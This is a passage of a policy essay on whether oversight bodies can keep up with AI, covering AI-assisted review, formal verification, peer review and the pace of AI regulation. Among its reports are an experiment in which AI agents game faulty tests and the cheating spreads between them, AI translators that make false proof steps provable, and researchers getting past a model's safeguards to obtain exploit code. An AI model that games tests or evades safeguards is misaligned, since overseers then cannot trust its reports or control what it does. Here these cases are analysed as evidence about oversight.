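Schmitz and colleagues note that the British government bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If AI helped everyone who is entitled to a benefit claim it, the cost would exceed the budget even if staff processed every form on time. Parliament would then have to pay what it had promised or openly promise less. I wouldn't count either as a failure of oversight.

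### What each response costs honest applicants

Fees are quick to introduce, and Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom of information requests. But whether a fee deters someone depends as much on their income as on the strength of their case. In the tax example, a £45 fee would stop both taxpayers from objecting, even the one who was almost certainly right. If the office refunded the fee to anyone who won, that taxpayer would lose only £4.50 on average and would object, while the one with a 10% chance would not. But the first taxpayer would still need £45 to spare, and the second might have an honest claim despite the low chance of winning. Fees also don't always keep numbers down. The US federal courts charge $405 to file a case, though they can waive it for people who cannot pay, and filings still rose.

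Caps do not burden most honest people, because few have more than one tax bill to dispute or five theorems to publish. ICLR's limit of one paper is harsher because it applies only to newcomers. Caps also do not limit the length of submissions, and they work only if people cannot evade them by using several names.

Identity checks close that loophole, and Schmitz and colleagues recommend them for the most exposed services. They can also help applicants if the office uses them to fill in details it already holds. But they make applying harder for people without the right documents or much skill with computers, who may need the service most. STOC's version ends anonymity, so unknown authors lose some protection against reviewers who favour famous names.

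Bans on AI-written text depend on identifying it correctly. *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine, closed to submissions in 2023 after receiving five times the usual number. It later reopened with its own way of screening out AI-written stories, which has worked so far, though Schneier and Sanders doubt that anybody can keep telling AI and human writing apart. Enforcing a ban with detection software can punish honest writers and miss people who disguise AI-written text. Georgetown Law cites research in which detectors wrongly flagged non-native English speakers unusually often, and another study in which paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%.

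The preprint server arXiv bans authors for a year only when there is unmistakable evidence that they did not check what an AI wrote, such as references to papers that do not exist. The rule therefore catches careless authors and does not affect those who use AI carefully.

Governments have also reduced what people can gain by flooding offices with requests. In the Netherlands, companies had been charging fees to lodge objections to property valuations on behalf of homeowners. A reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain kinds of request, while homeowners kept the right to object. This does little harm to honest applicants unless they relied on those companies. British employment tribunals have focused on requests for emergency orders ahead of the full hearing. *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (Dino, 2026) reports guidance that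 stresses how strong a case must be before a judge will grant one. That may free judges' time, at some risk to people with an urgent case they cannot yet prove.

The evidence on whether these measures work is poor. Schmitz and colleagues judge that the quick measures appear effective, such as Japan's blocking of some internet addresses and the batch dismissal of consultation responses in Germany and Japan. But they did not measure success, and a drop in submissions doesn't prove it, because submissions would also fall if people with good claims gave up. To know whether a measure worked, an office would have to find out how many of those people there were.

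Extra capacity avoids that problem, but it is slow to build. New judges need funding and training, and redesigning a service can take years. Structured forms are a cheaper start. A 500-word limit prevents a claimant from submitting 4,000 pages, but an unusual case may not fit the form. The most common response, in 21 of the dataset's 84 cases, was for governments to use AI themselves, mostly for a single step such as sorting comments or spotting forged certificates. This could burden honest applicants the least, provided that the software doesn't discard claims that deserve a hearing.

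## Whether AI can help institutions check faster

The tools that help people write more complaints, claims and papers can also help institutions read them. If these tools speed up checking as much as they have sped up writing, today's backlogs may last only until courts and councils catch up.

Weyl, Evans and White make the broadest case for this in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, an essay that Noema magazine published in 2026 with the support of a 23-member coalition. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue goals compatible with human values. Weyl and colleagues also want "reverse alignment", a large, coordinated investment in redesigning institutions, laws and skills so that societies can use AI safely. They complain that this work gets a tiny fraction of the money spent on making AI more capable. If they are right, oversight is slow partly because very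 few people have funded efforts to speed it up.

In their plan, courts would use AI to screen cases under human supervision. Governments would keep permanent records of decisions made with AI for legislators and the public to inspect. Citizens would get free legal models to help them challenge officials. The essay's best example of success is Taiwan, where civic technologists used a tool called Pol.is after protesters occupied the legislature in 2014. Pol.is groups participants by opinion and identifies statements with support across the groups, which gives officials a place to start when thousands of people have commented.

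The essay also warns about India's digital identity system, which covers more than 1.3 billion people and lets the government pay many of them directly. Failed identity checks have denied some of the poorest people food rations and pensions, so an automated check can be fast and still reject people who are entitled to help. Weyl and colleagues don't test how accurately AI would screen cases or sort research papers. The best evidence on its accuracy comes from tasks where something other than an AI's opinion can settle whether a check was right.

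### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a program or proof meets its specification, the exact statement of what it is supposed to do. Someone writes the specification and the proof in a formal language. A proof checker, such as Lean or Rocq, then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

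A proof checker makes it safe to let an unreliable author write the proof. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. Nobody needs to read the proof to know that it is valid. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a complete 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem. The original proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it.

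Formal verification of software used to be too slow for almost everyone. The best-known example is seL4, the kernel (or core) of an operating system. According to *Case Studies*, a web page about verified software, seL4 has 8,700 lines of code, and its 200,000-line proof took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The work took a few weeks. Even if all 15 named authors had worked on nothing else for six weeks, the total would be less than two person-years.

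*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a result that would take a person about 25 working years to read, at one line a second for eight hours a day. A computer checked the proofs, which adds real review capacity because they were too long for people to read in practice.

The new proofs establish less than the seL4 proof, however. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that programs built from the libraries would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of one kind of computer. A library with such a proof could still calculate the wrong answer. The proofs are still valuable, because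 attackers often exploit memory errors, and Claude found and patched bugs in the process.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof checker cannot determine whether the specification describes what people wanted. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is 9 × 5, or 45. The researchers changed the 45 to 51 and asked an AI translator to put the false statement into Lean. The translator declared x to be a natural number (a whole number, zero or above). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. The proof would be valid, but it would not show that the original claim is true.

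Cornish and colleagues tested eight AI systems on 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning, each in a correct version and a deliberately incorrect version. All four specialised translators often turned false steps into true ones, and those that translated correct steps best did so most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did so much less often. In a separate test of a system for checking students' proofs, *LeanSide* (2026) reports that experts found unfaithful translations of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Repairing mistakes helps someone writing a proof, but it is a serious fault in oversight because the reviewer is looking for those mistakes.

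Software has the same problem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database system. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with the actual program. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, which has an interest in stressing how much expertise is still necessary, but their example supports the point.

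Proofs also protect only the parts of a system they cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer used Claude to attack a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. In more than 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is a very good result. But it did find one in the software that runs Lean programs, and it found a way to crash the program through a part that nobody had verified.

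People still have to read specifications, and AI can produce those quickly too. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than experts can examine. Keles wants anyone who claims that software is formally verified to name the properties proved and the components trusted without proof.

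Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes reducing human checking by having people write and check one generator of specifications for a whole class of tasks, such as translating code from one language to another. If that takes 80 hours, the human effort comes to 48 minutes a task for 100 tasks and 29 seconds a task for 10,000. Unlike a reviewer who skims, the generator is as thorough for 10,000 tasks as for 100. But an error in it would affect every task, and the method works only where tasks are similar enough to share a definition of success. That may be true of translating code, but it isn't true of deciding whether a tenant has been treated unfairly.

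### Reading mammograms

Researchers can test a screening method by waiting to see which women turn out to have cancer, even though nobody can write a formal specification of what cancer looks like on an X-ray. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that did this. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them look for cancers.

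Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the higher detection rate did not come from more false alarms. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI reduced radiologists' screen reading by 44% in the interim results. For every 1,000 women, that would mean about 1,120 readings instead of 2,000.

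The trial also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers met their goal of showing that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure.

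These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists, probably because those experiments made the AI wrong unusually often. In real screening, AI can occasionally mislead doctors and still help them on balance. A radiologist also read every scan in the trial, so it is evidence for sharing the work with AI but can't show what would happen without one.

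This is the best evidence that AI can add review capacity in a task that requires judgement. The final results came almost five years after the first women joined the trial, partly because the researchers had to wait up to two years for missed cancers to appear. AI developers release new models every few months. A hospital could not get evidence of the same quality for each new version in time, so it would have to rely on shorter tests and watch its own results closely.

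### Peer review

Whether a research paper deserves publication is harder to settle, because experts disagree and no later diagnosis shows who was right. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) cites studies by NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which 16% to 23% of papers could have been accepted or rejected depending on which group reviewed them. If an AI reviewer disagreed with a committee about a fifth of the papers, it might be as good as a second committee or much worse, and the organisers could not tell which from the rate of disagreement alone.

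The largest trial avoided this difficulty by having AI comment on the reviews instead of judging the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which took place at the ICLR conference, where 11,603 submissions had produced almost 45,000 reviews. The researchers randomly selected half of the reviews for feedback. An AI system read each one alongside the paper and looked for vague criticism, rude remarks and questions that the paper already answered. The feedback took about a minute per review and cost about 50 cents, and reviewers were free to ignore it.

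Of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, 26.6% were revised, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. The revised reviews were also about 80 words longer, and *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis* notes that people rate longer reviews more highly even when the extra words add no information. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be due to length.

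Even if all of the improvement is real, the trial doesn't show that the conference could handle more papers. Reviewers who acted on the feedback did extra work and authors had more to read, so AI improved the oversight without making it faster. AI might save time on simpler jobs, such as identifying incomplete submissions, which *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) lists among AI's existing uses. A system that ranked papers by importance would save much more time, but the conference organisers would have little way of knowing which good papers it had ranked too low.

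### Public consultations

AI sorts consultation responses quickly, as the British planning tool showed. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (2025) suggests that language models can also sort responses to American government requests for information in minutes instead of weeks. Most of the evidence on how accurately AI sorts responses comes from similar tasks.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to label students' written comments with seven themes. Its labels matched a human researcher's on 95.9% of the decisions in a sample of 200 comments. Some of that agreement is easy to achieve, because most themes don't apply to most comments. If each theme applied to 15% of them, software that never applied any theme would still agree 85% of the time. The model did far better than that, and is probably accurate enough to count how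 many people mentioned a topic such as traffic.

AI and people agree less when the AI has to describe something in its own words. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (2026) compared AI and human descriptions of government policies. The descriptions overlapped fully or largely in about three-quarters of cases, and not at all in 9.5%. The AI gave more detail about procedure, while people paid more attention to a policy's broader aims.

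A planner needs more than a count of themes. Suppose one resident out of 2,000 writes that a particular drain blocks every winter and floods the site. An AI that sorts comments by theme would correctly label this one "flooding", perhaps along with 300 others, and the planner would miss the one fact that might change the decision. Having AI search for specific, checkable claims and pass them to the planner in full would make better use of the time saved.

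Residents seem to want something like this division of work. In interviews for *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), many of the 21 participants accepted AI for tagging, grouping and flagging comments but wanted people to make the final decisions about analysis and wording. The sample is too small to represent a country, but the participants' view fits the argument that officials owe the people they consult a hearing as well as an accurate summary, and that a hearing takes officials' time.

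### When the checker makes the same mistake

Many institutions will be tempted to have one AI system check another because it costs almost nothing. How much this helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose a drafting tool gets 80 of 800 letters wrong. A checker that catches 80% of those errors leaves 16 bad letters, and a second, equally good checker that fails independently leaves about three. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the drafting tool and catches only 20% of the errors, 64 bad letters remain. A second copy of that checker may approve the same 64.

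There is now some mixed evidence on the shared errors that worried Catalini, Hui and Wu. Tolmach and Klaus cite research in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. Catching three-quarters is useful, but not enough for software that must not fail. It is unclear how many of the misses came from shared blind spots, because some of the faults may have been hard for anyone to see.

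AI judges did better on a narrower question. Cornish and colleagues used AI to confirm that their spoiled reasoning steps were wrong, and compared one of the judges with human annotators on 219 of those steps. The two agreed 95.9% of the time, and the AI was stricter in seven of the nine disagreements. AI can therefore check AI for some kinds of error, but an institution has to measure how well it does so for each kind, for instance by planting errors and seeing which ones both systems miss.

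Checking a model's work with a different company's model may help, though models trained on much the same text can still share mistakes. Checking it against a different source of evidence, such as the proof checker Lean or the official table of appeal deadlines, helps more because neither is prone to a language model's mistakes.

### When catching a bad example isn't enough

A checker can also catch nearly every violation and still fail to stop violations from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 AI agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, so agents could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. They could instead report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat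 had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer to read the code. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, where nearly all cheats were marked as rejected. Agents could see from the mark that the code was unacceptable, but they could also learn from the code how to pass the test. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

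Honest agents could do a lot to stop cheating from spreading. When nobody objected, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number was 12 after one warning about the faulty test and two after a second warning. The model also mattered, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These results don't show how common such cheating is in ordinary offices. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Still, an office that rejects a bad draft should also remove it from any files its agents consult and repair whatever check rewarded it. Otherwise, a faster reviewer may keep rejecting new copies of the same mistake.

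### Who answers for an approval

Some engineers want software to enforce the rules itself because people are too slow. Rahul Chandel argues for this in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a blog post for the computing magazine CACM. Chandel's team ran a platform that sent two million notices a second across 47 markets, while every new algorithm waited weeks for legal and compliance review. Chandel proposes writing policies as code that the system applies automatically.

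A reader objected that governance requires the governor to be separate from the governed, and compared the idea to letting companies write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replied that people would still write the rules, the software would apply them to routine decisions, and complex cases would go to a human expert. This answer is reasonable for a spending limit or a list of banned accounts, but less convincing when a rule needs interpretation, because the software would then decide what the rule means and which cases are complex enough for a person to see.

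Somebody also has to answer for mistakes. A parent who gets the wrong deadline needs a person with the authority to explain the error, correct it and, if necessary, accept a late appeal. It would be unfair to blame a clerk who had 20 seconds to approve each letter. It would be fairer to hold responsible the manager who decided that the checker was good enough, and to require that manager to know its error rate. The permanent records that Weyl and colleagues recommend could show which version of the checker approved a letter and what source it used, but they would help only if the office examined some of them.

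Weyl and colleagues also warn that AI may strengthen the institutions that most need oversight. It makes investigation, surveillance and enforcement cheaper, and governments' executive branches do most of this work. If a tax office can open ten times as many investigations while the courts hear appeals at the same speed as before, oversight of the office becomes weaker.

### Real capacity and the look of it

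In the hypothetical office where 83 reports a day reach a reviewer who can check 60, AI that safely cleared 30% of the reports would leave about 58 a day. The reviewer could barely keep up, and delays would be long. If AI instead wrote a page of comments on every report, even good comments would make the backlog worse unless they shortened the reviewer's own check.

The Swedish researchers could say "safely" because they followed the women for two years. An office can justify the word more easily by having someone carefully read a random sample of the reports that the AI cleared. Without that check, it can't tell whether the 25 reports a day that nobody reads are sound, and a shorter queue is not evidence that they are.

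The education department's most useful checker might be simple software that compares the deadline in every school appeals letter with a list the policy team keeps up to date. If a faulty briefing document had put the wrong date into 80 letters, the software would catch all 80. A more sophisticated AI that checked the letters against the same briefing document would approve them all.

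## How fast governments act and whether they can slow deployment

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its requirements apply in stages, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025. Rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now inspect these models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

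The duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a school place, were also due to start in August 2026. They include Article 14's requirement for human oversight. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product. August 2028 is more than seven years after the proposal.

The table compares the Act's progress with AI's. The comparison for 2021 comes from Amodei, and the percentages come from the *Remote Labor Index*.

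| Date | Stage of the AI Act | AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Proposal | Even a year later, models could hardly write a sensible line of code |
| August 2024 | Entry into force | ChatGPT was 20 months old, and OpenAI's first reasoning model was a month away |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply | The best agent matched professionals on 2.5% of projects (October 2025) |
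| August 2026 | Enforcement of those rules begins | The best agent matched them on 41.3% (November 2026) |
| December 2027 | Most high-risk duties apply | Unknown |

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that another year or two of progress at the same rate would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is right, the high-risk duties, which the Commission designed before ChatGPT existed, will take effect at about the same time as such AI arrives.

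Some of those duties will remain useful as AI improves. A rule that somebody must be able to overrule a hiring system makes as much sense for a very capable model as for a crude one. Postponing it leaves job applicants without that protection for 16 more months.

Much of the delay came after legislators voted in 2024, and a quicker vote would not have fixed it. EU countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise AI systems, but nearly a year later only a limited number, including Italy and Ireland, had told the Commission whom to contact. A code of practice for general-purpose models was two months late. Guidance on reporting serious incidents was due in August 2025, but the Commission had still not published the final version in July 2026. The technical standards for high-risk systems were also late, which was a large part of the case for postponement.

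The postponement went from proposal to law in just over eight months, about a fifth of the time the original Act had needed. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, and its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced a deal the following May. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

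The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Arba Kokalari, who helped steer the amendment through, telling entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The EU can evidently legislate fast when the change is narrow, a deadline is close and companies want the result. The amendment also weakened a duty that matters to reviewers. Companies used to have to do their best to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough, but now they only have to support their learning.

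### American states

California passed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Part of that delay was a political choice, since Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.

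New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours for such reports. It takes effect in January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits don't begin until 2028.

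The states moved faster than the EU partly because they attempted less. Their laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Disclosure helps a government decide whether to intervene, but it does not by itself stop a dangerous release.

### An order that took effect in hours

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone "within hours" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

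The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

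Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, every other model the company tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others can easily check the claim, and the government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

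Commerce could act this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send one without first publishing a draft rule or inviting comments. It also gave Anthropic no specific account of the danger. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the order had no published criteria and relied on a third party's claim.

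Its legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. It is also unclear whether answering a prompt counts as exporting a model.

The secrecy made it hard to rule out retaliation. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and the defence secretary celebrated the order. If Commerce had published criteria, outsiders could have judged whether it was treating Anthropic like any other company.

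The government took only three days to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it lacked an agreed way to decide whether it should. Weyl and colleagues are therefore only partly right that the episode exposed how far AI has outpaced the institutions that govern it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no choice but to issue private, one-off orders. Slow lawmaking can thus lead the executive to act hastily under laws written for other purposes, much as Scheuerman feared.

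### The ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to make fake nude images of real people. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* reported that by January 2026 researchers had identified dozens of these apps, with more than 705 million downloads in total. That month Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok, and the EU began investigating Grok's deployment on X after a scandal over child sexual abuse material.

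The European Parliament was already considering the Commission's proposal to postpone the high-risk duties, and members used it to introduce a ban on "nudification" apps, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The ban covers systems designed to make such images and, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent people from making them. It has applied since 2 December 2026, less than seven months after negotiators agreed on it. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

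NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) cites an analysis, commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament, which found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the first afternoon of the ban. The ten sites had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green, compared a ban that nobody enforces to a speed limit without speed cameras.

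One afternoon is too short to judge enforcement, but the EU has to reach many site owners, and the only site that seemed to have closed was one under Estonian law. Commerce had to reach only Anthropic, a well-known company that ran the models on its own servers and could switch them off centrally. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such tools from spreading, which is sensible because a few large companies can block many small ones.

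Both governments used procedures that were already under way or already law, and both chose a narrow target and a danger that was easy to explain. The European ban went through negotiation and votes, so it kept most of the usual deliberation, but preparation for enforcing it lagged. Meta and Google have their European headquarters in Ireland, where the AI office that shares responsibility for enforcement was only five months old. The American government enforced its measure immediately, but the public reasons and independent tests came later or not at all.

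### Acting before the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk acting too early or too late, and the EU has done both. The first draft of the AI Act came early and left out general-purpose models, while the ban on nudification apps came after the apps had been downloaded hundreds of millions of times. In May 2026, the Commission reviewed the Act's original bans, which had applied for 15 months, and concluded that it was too early to tell how well they were working.

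Governments also learn less by waiting with AI than with most products. If a careful study takes 18 months and companies replace their models every six, the results describe a model three generations old. The study may still be useful, because some faults persist from one model to the next, but nobody can assume that a particular fault will.

One response is to require disclosure first and use what it reveals to write stricter rules later. In January 2026, Transformer objected that Amodei, who then favoured this approach, also expected extremely powerful AI within a year or two. It doubted that binding rules could pass in less than a year when a fairly light disclosure law had taken almost three. The objection is strong against anyone who shares that forecast, but it somewhat overstates how long legislation must take, because the three years include a veto and a long period when few politicians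 thought the subject urgent.

Governments can also prepare before they know which danger will appear. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses a proposal to build institutional capacity aggressively now because the risks are uncertain. Staff who know how to test a model will be useful whether the problem turns out to be cyberattacks or something nobody has thought of. But prevention wins few votes, and many EU countries were late to name an authority even when the law required it.

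### Testing with the power to block a release

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The result shows that politicians would have some public support for slowing AI development, but not which measures people would accept or what they would give up.

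Amodei wants the government to regulate the most advanced models as it regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified outside body, either a public agency or a government-authorised private firm. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the risk were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release. The law would limit this power to those four dangers and include safeguards against political favouritism.

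This would shorten the law's delay, because Congress would write the procedure once and testers could update the tests for each new model. It would do little about everyday mistakes, such as a drafting tool giving parents the wrong deadline for a school appeal, which poses none of the four dangers.

Fable shows why a government would need the power to reverse a release as well as to block one. Before the launch, American and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, yet the government still received the Amazon report within three days of the release. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently provide perfect protection. If so, a rule requiring unbeatable safeguards would stop every release, so testers would have to decide how serious a weakness must be to justify stopping one.

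The best objection is that large companies may end up writing the standards they are judged by. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of such weaknesses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a technique adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. These criteria are reasonable, but Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies its computing power and produced the report that led to the order. A public agency could draw on the companies' expertise and make the final decision itself, but it would have to pay enough to hire people who understand the models.

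A fixed threshold of computing power also goes out of date. If developers halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then in three years a model as capable as one exactly at today's threshold could use an eighth as much and escape testing. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in smaller companies that find the tests harder to afford.

### Staged release and pauses

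In a staged release, a company gives a model to a few users first and widens access as it learns what goes wrong. Anthropic had introduced Mythos this way earlier in 2026. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government did much the same when it relaxed its order. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back several days before the public regained Fable. When a model is good at finding software flaws, even a short head start lets defenders repair some of them.

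But staged release requires somebody to choose who gets access first, and large American companies are the most likely to benefit. A small group of users may also miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, it has less than a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100,000. The head start ends as soon as a competitor releases an equally capable model to everyone, so staged release works best when all the leading companies do it.

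Competition is an even bigger problem for a pause, in which developers stop training or releasing stronger models for a time. Suppose one country's companies are six months ahead of another's. If they alone pause for three months, they lose half their lead, and if they pause for a year, they fall six months behind. Transformer reports that when members of Britain's House of Lords asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence, a minister replied that leading the world in developing and deploying AI "is the way that will keep us safest of all".

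That reply assumes that the leading country will use its lead to make AI safer. If every government reasons this way, none will stop, even if all would prefer a slower race. An international agreement could solve this, but each side would need a way to verify that the others were complying. A US order could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.7, although in Anthropic's tests that model could do everything in the Amazon report.

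Short pauses with a specific purpose are easier to defend. The 18 days without Fable gave Anthropic time to build the new filter and government researchers time to test it. A year-long pause "to let society catch up" would achieve much less unless governments had decided how to use it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down advanced models, but only after a catastrophic incident. The bill would give emergency orders a clearer legal basis than export law does.

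### Soft law and rules that update themselves

In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* (2021), Gary Marchant recommends addressing the pacing problem through soft law, meaning guidelines and standards that governments cannot directly enforce. He argues that soft law is easier to try out and abandon than legislation, and that it can apply across borders. Legislation can also take a very long time. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology 15 years after some experts insisted that only binding law could govern it.

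Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. The successful ones tended to have legitimacy and some indirect means of enforcement. In stem cell research, for example, top journals publish work only from scientists who follow the agreed standards. Courts can also hold a company liable for ignoring an established code, and insurers can refuse to cover the company.

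Companies follow such codes most readily when they benefit, as with a standard that makes their products work together. Marchant acknowledges that companies are harder to persuade when guidelines reduce their profits. Slowing deployment usually reduces profits, so soft law is probably a poor way to do it unless customers, insurers or courts make carelessness expensive.

A legislature can instead write a binding rule that changes with the technology. Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, suggests that elected representatives set broad limits and let a standing body of experts make rapid technical decisions within them, subject to audit. Regulators could also set the performance a system must achieve and let developers decide how to achieve it. Governments can also speed up adoption. Enow was responding to a January 2026 Pentagon directive that requires the military to deploy the latest AI models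 within 30 days of their public release.

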